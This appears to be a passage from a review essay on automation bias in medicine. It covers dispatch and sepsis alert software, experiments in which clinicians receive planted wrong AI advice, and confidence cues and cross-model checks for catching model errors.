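Judged by outcome, the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with the alert in front of them are cases of under-reliance, but it is harder to say that the dispatchers decided badly. A dispatcher who has listened to the caller and does not suspect an arrest disagrees with the software, and its average accuracy no longer applies to her case. About 54 of the 1,573 alarms that would have changed the response were true (3.4%, or one in 29), so rejecting such an alarm can be reasonable.

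Whether dispatchers should follow the alarm depends on how many ambulances it is worth sending to find one more cardiac arrest, and a dispatcher can't settle that during a call. The ambulance service could have settled it beforehand, for instance by requiring dispatchers to follow the alarm whenever enough ambulances were free. Blomberg and colleagues interpret the result mainly as a failure to comply, and say they should have taught the dispatchers more about the software. Training might well have increased compliance, but finding each extra arrest would still have required sending 28 ambulances. Blomberg and colleagues also recommend making the software more specific, so that it raises fewer false alarms, which would reduce that number.

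Under the protocol, dispatchers could either ignore the alert or send the full response. A third option would be to ask one more question after an alert, such as whether the patient's chest is rising and falling. Suppose the answer correctly indicates whether there is an arrest 80% of the time, both for patients in arrest and for those who are not. Dispatchers who sent the full response only when the answer suggested an arrest would find 43 of the 54 missed arrests and send 304 extra ambulances, or about 7 for each arrest found. Asking the question takes a few seconds, which is roughly the length of the software's head start.

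The 80% may be optimistic, because the software and the dispatcher rely on the same caller for information. A later analysis of the software's errors found that the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. These can mislead a dispatcher too, and asking the same frightened caller a second question may not correct the mistake.

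### Dispatch research up to 2026

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past records, but none of these tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Two used large language models, but only with scenarios or simulated calls. In a Swedish evaluation in real use, cardiac arrest software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers, a lead similar to the one in Copenhagen.

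Only two of the 18 studies were randomised trials. The second, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), took place in Sweden at times when there were not enough free ambulances for the patients who needed one. Software gave dispatch nurses a risk score for each waiting low-priority patient, and the nurses decided who got the first free ambulance. They prioritised correctly 68.3% of the time with the scores and 62.5% without them. The difference is barely significant, and Lee and colleagues judge the trial to be at high risk of bias. Still, the design avoids the main difficulty of the Copenhagen trial, because the ambulance will go to one of these patients anyway. A wrong score may mean that the wrong patient gets it first, but it doesn't add a trip.

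Stroke is harder to recognise by phone than cardiac arrest, and so far researchers have tested software to detect it only on recorded calls. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, trained a model on Norwegian calls combined with patients' medical records. It detected 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6% of other calls. Strokes made up 23% of the calls in their data, but local totals suggest the real share is roughly 1%. At that rate, the same accuracy would produce about 25 false alarms for each true one. The researchers had not tuned the alarm threshold, so a later version may do better.

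The model also detected 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed, but it cleared only 9 of 41 patients whom they had wrongly suspected of having one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the model would help more with missed strokes than with false alarms.

On calls from 2021, a Danish stroke model found 63.0% of strokes with a positive predictive value of 24.9%, while call handlers found 52.7% with a value of 17.1%, according to AAP's *ESOC 2023* (2023), a press release. If those results held in live use, following the software would mean fewer missed strokes and a smaller share of false alarms. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest software offered fewer missed cases but not a smaller share of false alarms, and its trial suggests that call handlers might not follow the advice anyway.

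### Asking clinicians to confirm or dismiss a sepsis alert

Hospital wards use similar software to detect sepsis, but doctors there have hours rather than seconds to decide, and they can examine the patient. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, searches patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis. When it finds them, an icon appears beside the patient's name without interrupting anyone's work. Clicking the icon opens a page that lists the reasons for the alert, the estimated risk and the sepsis treatments the patient has already had. The page then prompts the clinician to enter whether the patient has sepsis. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it on to a doctor.

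*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient visits over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered a judgment for 89% of the alerts, most within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. That share may be fairly high partly because the developers, after feedback from clinicians, had changed the system to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction.

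Researchers later used the records to classify which patients had had sepsis. Clinicians had confirmed 71% of the alerts they judged for patients with sepsis and about 25% of those for other patients, so they could tell true alarms from false ones, though far from perfectly. By this classification, about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients without sepsis, and about one in eight of those they dismissed was for a patient who had it. Both error rates may be overstated, because experts disagree about how to identify sepsis from records.

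*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a further analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the TREWS alert system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians who confirmed an alert within three hours ordered antibiotics a median of nearly two hours sooner, after adjustment for differences between patients. Prompt confirmation was also associated with fewer deaths.

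Alert confirmations were not assigned at random, so a lower death rate among patients with confirmed alerts does not show that confirming them saves lives. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 have plain signs and 10% of them die, while 400 have a complicated illness and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the plain cases and 50% of the complicated ones, and confirming has no effect on any patient. Of the 680 patients with a confirmed alert, 88 (12.9%) die, compared with 52 (16.3%) of the other 320. The rates differ only because doctors confirm the plain cases more often.

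Something like this happened with TREWS. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert for a septic patient who lacked the typical symptoms or was more severely ill. The researchers adjusted for severity and other recorded differences, but could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a doctor's impression at the bedside. A doctor who already suspected sepsis would have quickly confirmed the alert and treated the patient, and might have treated the patient just as quickly without the alert. Testing whether the alerts themselves help requires showing them for some patients and hiding them for others, as in Copenhagen.

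### The Epic sepsis model

Many more hospitals use a sepsis warning from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the alarm threshold studied, the model would have flagged 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of them had sepsis and had not already received timely antibiotics, so the alert could have improved treatment for about one flagged patient in 38. As in Copenhagen, the alarms were less useful than their positive predictive value suggested, because staff were already acting in many of the cases that were correctly flagged.

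Epic had published much better results. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to a different definition of sepsis, and says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes. Another problem was that the first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it had partly learned to detect that a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites an accuracy of 87% that fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

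Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged then developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. For the cases it caught, the warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

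Those percentages count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. A nurse has to answer each alert as it appears. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours, a positive predictive value of 3% to 5% per alert.

Whether that is too low depends on what staff do in response to the alert. If a nurse needs five minutes to check a patient, then at 21 to 35 alerts per case, catching one case takes two to three hours of nursing time, which a hospital might consider worthwhile. Giving antibiotics after every alert would mean treating 20 to 34 patients who are not about to develop sepsis for each one who is. The threshold formula therefore gives different results for the same alert, because C is small for checking a patient and larger for a course of antibiotics.

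Even a true alert may come too late to help. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. The clinicians would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis, which is the point many models are trained to predict. A model that predicted that point three hours ahead would still alert staff, on average, four hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

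### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms start to pay less attention to all alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue. In *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, reflexively dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient who seems stable. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are already stretched.

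A nurse who has seen 30 false alarms and one true one is right to expect the next to be false. This becomes dangerous if she stops checking her patients, because she will then treat one who is grey and confused the same as one who is sitting up and eating. The clinicians using TREWS had not reached that point, since they confirmed true alerts far more often than false ones. But they were less likely to respond to an alert if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours. A rush of new admissions had no clear effect on their responses, so the number of alerts was probably part of the cause.

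Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues estimated that an eight-hour silence after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. Raising the threshold would remove more false alarms but miss more sepsis, and the Epic model already missed 40% of cases at the setting they studied. Limongi suggests letting a nurse record her disagreement with one click, so the hospital can use the records to recalibrate the model. If she has to write a justification each time, agreeing with the machine becomes easier than disagreeing. This is even more of a problem where staff risk punishment for overriding, which a later section covers.

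### Trials of sepsis alerts

The evidence from emergency departments is more encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. But much of the research on sepsis alerts is not randomised, and hospitals that install alerts often train staff and change their procedures at the same time.

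The largest randomised trial on wards, SCREEN, took place in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021 and included 60,055 patients. Its alert used a simple rule rather than machine learning, and went off when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. All the wards began with the alert hidden, then switched to a visible one in random order. According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones. After statistical adjustment, visible alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death.

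Adjustment was necessary because the visible alerts came later, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Of the patients on wards with visible alerts, 11.8% had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The benefit appeared only after adjustment, so it depends on the adjustment being right and is weaker evidence than a comparison of patients in hospital at the same time. Even after adjustment, kidney replacement therapy, resuscitation calls and a bowel infection linked to antibiotics were more common with visible alerts.

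When the alerts were visible, doctors acknowledged them for 72% of the patients who triggered one. Only 14.2% of these patients had a lactate test, a blood test that helps to show how serious sepsis is, within 12 hours, compared with 10.3% when the alerts were hidden. Many doctors may have looked at the patient and rightly decided that no test was needed. A hospital cannot tell from the number of acknowledgements whether doctors looked at the patient, because they can click to acknowledge an alert without doing so.

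Two smaller randomised trials from the systematic review of decision support measured how soon emergency department patients with sepsis received antibiotics. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes. In an American trial with 598 patients, the median time fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. The American system flagged the patient's record and also notified a pharmacist, who might call a doctor who had overlooked the flag. The trial tested the two together, so the flag alone might have achieved much less.

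## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong advice

The dispatchers in Copenhagen and the nurses with sepsis alerts often ignored correct alarms. To study the opposite mistake, following wrong advice, researchers usually insert errors into the advice on cases with a known answer. They can't readily do this with real patients, so most of the evidence comes from written cases, stored images and invented diseases.

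### Errors planted in ChatGPT's diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) that covered how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each case came with ChatGPT's recommendations, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

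The physicians whose advice contained errors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, far too large to attribute to chance. According to the trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, giving the findings for and against each, choosing one, and naming sensible next steps. They could therefore lose points in several places because of one wrong recommendation. The physicians given erroneous advice chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

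These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the group given flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors and was wrong about four times as often as the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who consulted it was probably larger than the average.

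Both groups had ChatGPT, so the gap between them combines the harm done by wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 76% of these cases correctly (a hypothetical figure), then right advice raised that by about 14 points and wrong advice lowered it by the same amount. If they would have managed only 62%, the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole gap came from right advice that only one group received. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training helped, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

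### Whether it matters that a machine gave the advice

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu said the result resembles the known effect of inaccurate information from any source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also lean toward that diagnosis. If that is all that happened, the physicians were susceptible to bad advice in general, and calling it automation bias attributes too much of the error to the machine.

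One more control group could show whether physicians made mistakes because they thought the advice came from a machine or because wrong advice misleads them whatever its source. Its members would read the same wrong recommendations but believe that a human colleague had written them. If they made as many mistakes as the physicians who thought the text came from ChatGPT, the AI label would not be the cause. If they made fewer, the difference would be automation bias. The experiment would also need to present correct recommendations under both labels, since physicians might pay more attention to one source whether or not its advice is right. A group given no advice would provide the missing baseline.

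An older experiment by Gaube and colleagues, *Do as AI say* (2021), used a similar design. Physicians examined chest X-rays together with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse under either label. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but physicians with less experience of X-rays did not.

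That result supports Zwaan and colleagues' explanation, though not quite conclusively for ChatGPT, whose fluent and confident text might persuade people more than it should. Sánchez calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Following wrong advice harms the patient equally whoever wrote it, but a hospital choosing a remedy needs to know whether doctors followed the advice because it came from a machine. Teaching them to distrust machines won't help much if they would have believed the same words from a colleague. A program's fault can also affect more patients, because it can produce the same wrong advice on every ward that uses the program, while a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient.

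### Wrong classifications that the outcomes contradict

The patients in the ChatGPT trial were fictional, so the physicians never saw the outcomes of their decisions. Doctors who do see outcomes might notice that the advice is wrong and stop following it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online.

Each physician met 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both halves. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or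 without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each half on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful drug:** share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug:** share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

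In the first experiment, the label was partly self-fulfilling. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, simply because physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" group. A physician who only counted recoveries would have thought the label was correct. To discover that it was wrong, she had to compare patients who had received the same treatment, but on average only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients went without the drug. The label also harmed the other group, in which about five more patients failed to recover. Both groups would have had the same chance of recovery if physicians had treated them equally.

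That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where about 21 of the 30 patients in each half recovered whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the patients with the favourable label. They may have been counting treated patients who got better, about 16 in one half and eight in the other.

The label accounts for only this 20-point gap in the overestimate. The rest arises because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without explicitly presenting the classification as an AI's, which also suggests that the effect does not require an AI.

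The paper also offers a more charitable interpretation of the physicians' behavior. The disease was invented, so they had no knowledge to check the label against, and nobody told them that the system was untested. Doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Deferring to the label was reasonable for the first few patients, but it is harder to defend after 60, particularly when the final question was about the drug's actual effect.

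An operator who nearly always accepts a machine's proposals has the same difficulty as these physicians. She sees what happens when she follows the advice but rarely what would have happened otherwise, so she may learn little about whether the advice is good, even from a long run of good outcomes.

### Counting the judgments that change

A more direct way to measure the influence of advice is to record each doctor's judgment before and after she sees it. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right both need counting. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, used this method with 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and decided whether each showed a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. They then judged the same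 photographs again with percentages that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented the percentages to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

When the advice was wrong, participants abandoned 174 of their 322 right answers, or 54%. When it was right, they corrected 784 of their 1,530 wrong answers, or 51%. They gave way to bad advice about as readily as to good advice, and the advice improved their results overall mainly because it was usually right. The figures for right advice need some caution because Hedman and colleagues report 75% accuracy with the advice, while the counts in their table imply 70%. The figures for wrong advice are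 consistent.

The 174 changes make up 54% of the right answers that were followed by wrong advice, 22% of all answers given with wrong advice, and 3% of all answers in the experiment. The 54% figure is the best measure of how easily wrong advice can lead a doctor to abandon a right answer. The 3% figure depends heavily on how many errors the researchers chose to plant.

Some of these changes would have happened without any advice, because people who look at an ambiguous picture twice don't always see the same thing. Participants also changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 284 cases, 9% of those in which the advice agreed with their first answer. The experiment did not measure this drift directly, which would have required another group to judge the pictures twice without advice. Since the drift may be greater for difficult pictures, subtracting 9 from 54 gives only a rough estimate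 of the effect of the wrong advice.

### Ten seconds to decide

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, which was accurate on about half the images and far off on many of the rest.

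The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for one kind of genetic test. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 67 switched to the AI's side of this cut-off, 29 of them from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The reported automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 as a share of all 560 estimates, so the comparable figure from the eardrum experiment is 3%, not 54%.

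By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had its help. Their typical error was 11.7 points instead of 13.6 without the countdown, and 12.2 instead of 15.3 with it. A better average does not guarantee better decisions when treatment depends on a cut-off. An expert who moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% has improved a lot without crossing the cut-off. One who moves from 27% to 23% when the truth is 26% has barely changed her estimate, but she has crossed the cut-off and the patient may miss a test.

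Reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. However, the reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe rather than more common. They may be right, but with only 19 reversals in each group and a wide spread of errors, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

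The evidence is firmer that the experts relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. On average they moved about 48% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's without the countdown and 54% with it, a statistically significant difference. An earlier report of the experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues' *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), gives figures for the reversals alone of 58% without the countdown and 65% with it. Relying more on the AI would increase the damage when it is wrong, though it would help when the AI is right. Studies in other fields have found both more and less reliance on automation under time limits, so this result may not hold for every task.

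The experts never did a second round without the AI, so some of the reversals might have happened without its advice. The two-week gap made the experts less likely to remember their first answers, but it also gave their judgment more time to change. The Swedish participants repeated the task straight away, which reduces that problem but makes it easier to remember an answer and stick to it. A countdown is also not much like the pressure in a pathology laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting, or in an emergency, where a doctor may be interrupted several times before she can decide.

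### How much experience protects

The best-known figures on experience come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard way of describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

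When the AI suggested the right category, radiologists at all levels of experience did about equally well. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

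The experiment compares different mammograms, all read with AI suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone on the 12 that came with wrong suggestions. If those 12 mammograms were harder to read, the AI didn't cause all of the fall in accuracy. In the eardrum experiment, the three photographs that came with wrong advice were harder. Before participants saw any advice, only 41% of their answers for those photographs were right, compared with 67% for the others.

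The same problem affects the comparison between novices and experts. On those three photographs, doctors with at least 11 years of experience were right 56% of the time without advice, and medical students 35%. With wrong advice, these figures fell to 36% and 17%. The experienced doctors were still much more accurate than the students, but their accuracy fell by about as many points. Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced physicians were not misled by the incorrect suggestions, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 20 points.

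Other studies find more resistance among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions. In the pathology experiment, the experts with the most years of practice closed about 18 percentage points less of the gap between their own estimate and the AI's than those with the fewest, though only two of the 28 experts had under five years.

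Such resistance is harmful if it extends to good advice, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may make too little use of an accurate system. The experienced doctors in Sweden seem to have avoided this. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 71% to 87%, as large a gain as the other groups made. Experience seems to help mainly because experts are more often right to begin with. It may also make them harder to sway, but the studies so far are too small to show by how much.

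### From planted errors to practice

The advice was wrong in half the cases for one group in the ChatGPT trial, in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and in 14% of the eardrum photographs. Sánchez points out that the rate in the mammography study is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Experiments need many errors to measure their effect, but the balance of benefit and harm depends on how common errors are. In the eardrum experiment, each 100 pieces of wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by a net 17, and each 100 pieces of right advice added 11. At those rates, the advice would do more harm than good only if more than about four in ten suggestions were wrong.

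In a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez describes, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and did not raise false alarms more often. Radiologists who often follow wrong suggestions in a laboratory can therefore still do better in real screening with a system that is seldom wrong. However, the trial did not count how many correct judgments radiologists abandoned because of the AI. Doctors may also be less likely to catch errors when they are rare, because a radiologist who has seen 500 good suggestions in a row has more reason to trust the next one.

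Planted errors may also fall on different cases from real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong diagnosis to a case that nearly every doctor would have got right, whereas real software may fail most often on cases that doctors also find hard. On hard cases, wrong advice has fewer correct answers to overturn, but doctors are also less able to notice the mistake. Before seeing any advice, the Swedish participants rated their confidence at 3.2 out of 6 for the three photographs that would come with wrong advice, compared with 4.0 for the others. Doctors probably want advice most when they are unsure. How obvious the error is also matters. The extreme doses that most of the Imperial physicians refused were much easier to spot than a plausible wrong diagnosis.

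Most of these experiments test errors of commission, but an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews suggests that errors of omission can be just as serious. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many such failures, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

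Doctors working from written cases or stored images also cannot examine the patient again, order another test or see that a treatment isn't working, any of which might alert them to bad advice. But they have no other patients waiting, and their mistakes harm nobody, so they may take more or less care than usual. These experiments don't show which of these differences matters most.

Most of the experiments also score a diagnosis, but what happens to the patient depends on what the doctor does next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, scored diagnosis and management separately. When the AI's estimate was wrong and the trainees still assigned the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right management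 in only 4.3%. An experiment that scored only the category would have counted that 19.4% as resistance to wrong advice.

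## Attempts to help doctors catch wrong advice

A remedy for automation bias has to make doctors doubt wrong advice more than right advice. A general warning that the software makes mistakes may lower their trust in both, so that they follow wrong advice less often but also reject more right advice. In an emergency, the remedy also has to fit within the time available.

### A traffic light beside the advice

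In the first ChatGPT trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 percentage points. The same team then tested a confidence cue, an on-screen signal of how far to trust a piece of advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light.

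The rating was the average confidence of three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) in the recommendation. According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so if the cues made no difference to the three sound ones, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. The interval includes both a trivial benefit and one that would make up for nearly all the harm seen in the first trial.

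The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because the stated accuracy was the same for every case and gave no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. Skitka's students often followed wrong instructions even though they underestimated their aid's accuracy.

Averaging the ratings can hide a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests is 85%, and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 95% and 70%. The average is just under 87%, so the light is orange, even though one model gave it a low rating. If the light turned red whenever any model gave a low rating, it would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore it, as nurses have learned to ignore sepsis alerts.

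The traffic light is the quickest of the remedies because a doctor can read it in a second. The three models need time to produce their ratings, but on a ward the software can run them before the doctor opens the patient's record. That is harder during an emergency call, where the evidence changes as the caller speaks. A red light also doesn't show the right answer, so the doctor still needs time to work it out. The physicians in the trial had about 75 minutes for six cases, or just over 12 minutes per case.

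### When the models share the error

A second model can be useful because a model that is confidently wrong will not flag its own mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives the example of a model that confidently gives the wrong year, 1942, while a second model rates that year as improbable. The check works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake.

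Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a model's advice is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a second model that checks the advice misjudges 100 of the 1,000. If the two models' errors are independent, the checker approves 10 of the 100 wrong recommendations. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it approves 37, and 4.2% of approved advice is wrong instead of 1.2%. That is still better than 10% for unchecked advice, but it may not be good enough for a drastic treatment. If wrong advice does 30 times as much harm as right advice does good, acting on advice is worthwhile only when it is at least about 97% likely to be right. Approved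 advice meets that threshold if the errors are independent (98.8%), but not with the correlation (95.8%).

Correlated errors make a red light less unreliable than a green one. In this example, half the recommendations that the checker rejects are wrong, whatever the correlation, although it rejects fewer recommendations when errors are correlated. A red light is therefore a good reason for a doctor to check, but a green light doesn't prove that checking is unnecessary.

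Qazi's team took the precaution of using models from different companies, but this may help less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Each model's error rate mattered as much as how similar its errors were to the other's.

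*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The mistakes that better models still make may therefore be harder for another good model to catch. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

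Asking one model the same question several times gives even less protection. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a small language model on medical exam questions, asking each one eight times. The model gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. A larger model would make fewer mistakes, but its repeated mistakes would look just as unanimous. When the model was then shown evidence against its answers, it was several times more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones, but it kept most of the wrong ones.

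*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that models agreed more after consulting each other on medical questions, but were no more accurate. Their agreement before the discussion was a better guide to whether an answer was right, so a traffic light should use ratings that the models give separately.

Qazi's trial probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice. GPT-5.1 both wrote the advice and helped to rate it, but the researchers had planted the errors, so it was not rating its own mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may well fail to catch it, and so may the other two raters. A fairer test would use cases that ChatGPT really gets wrong and report how often the light turns red for them.

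### Judging before seeing the advice

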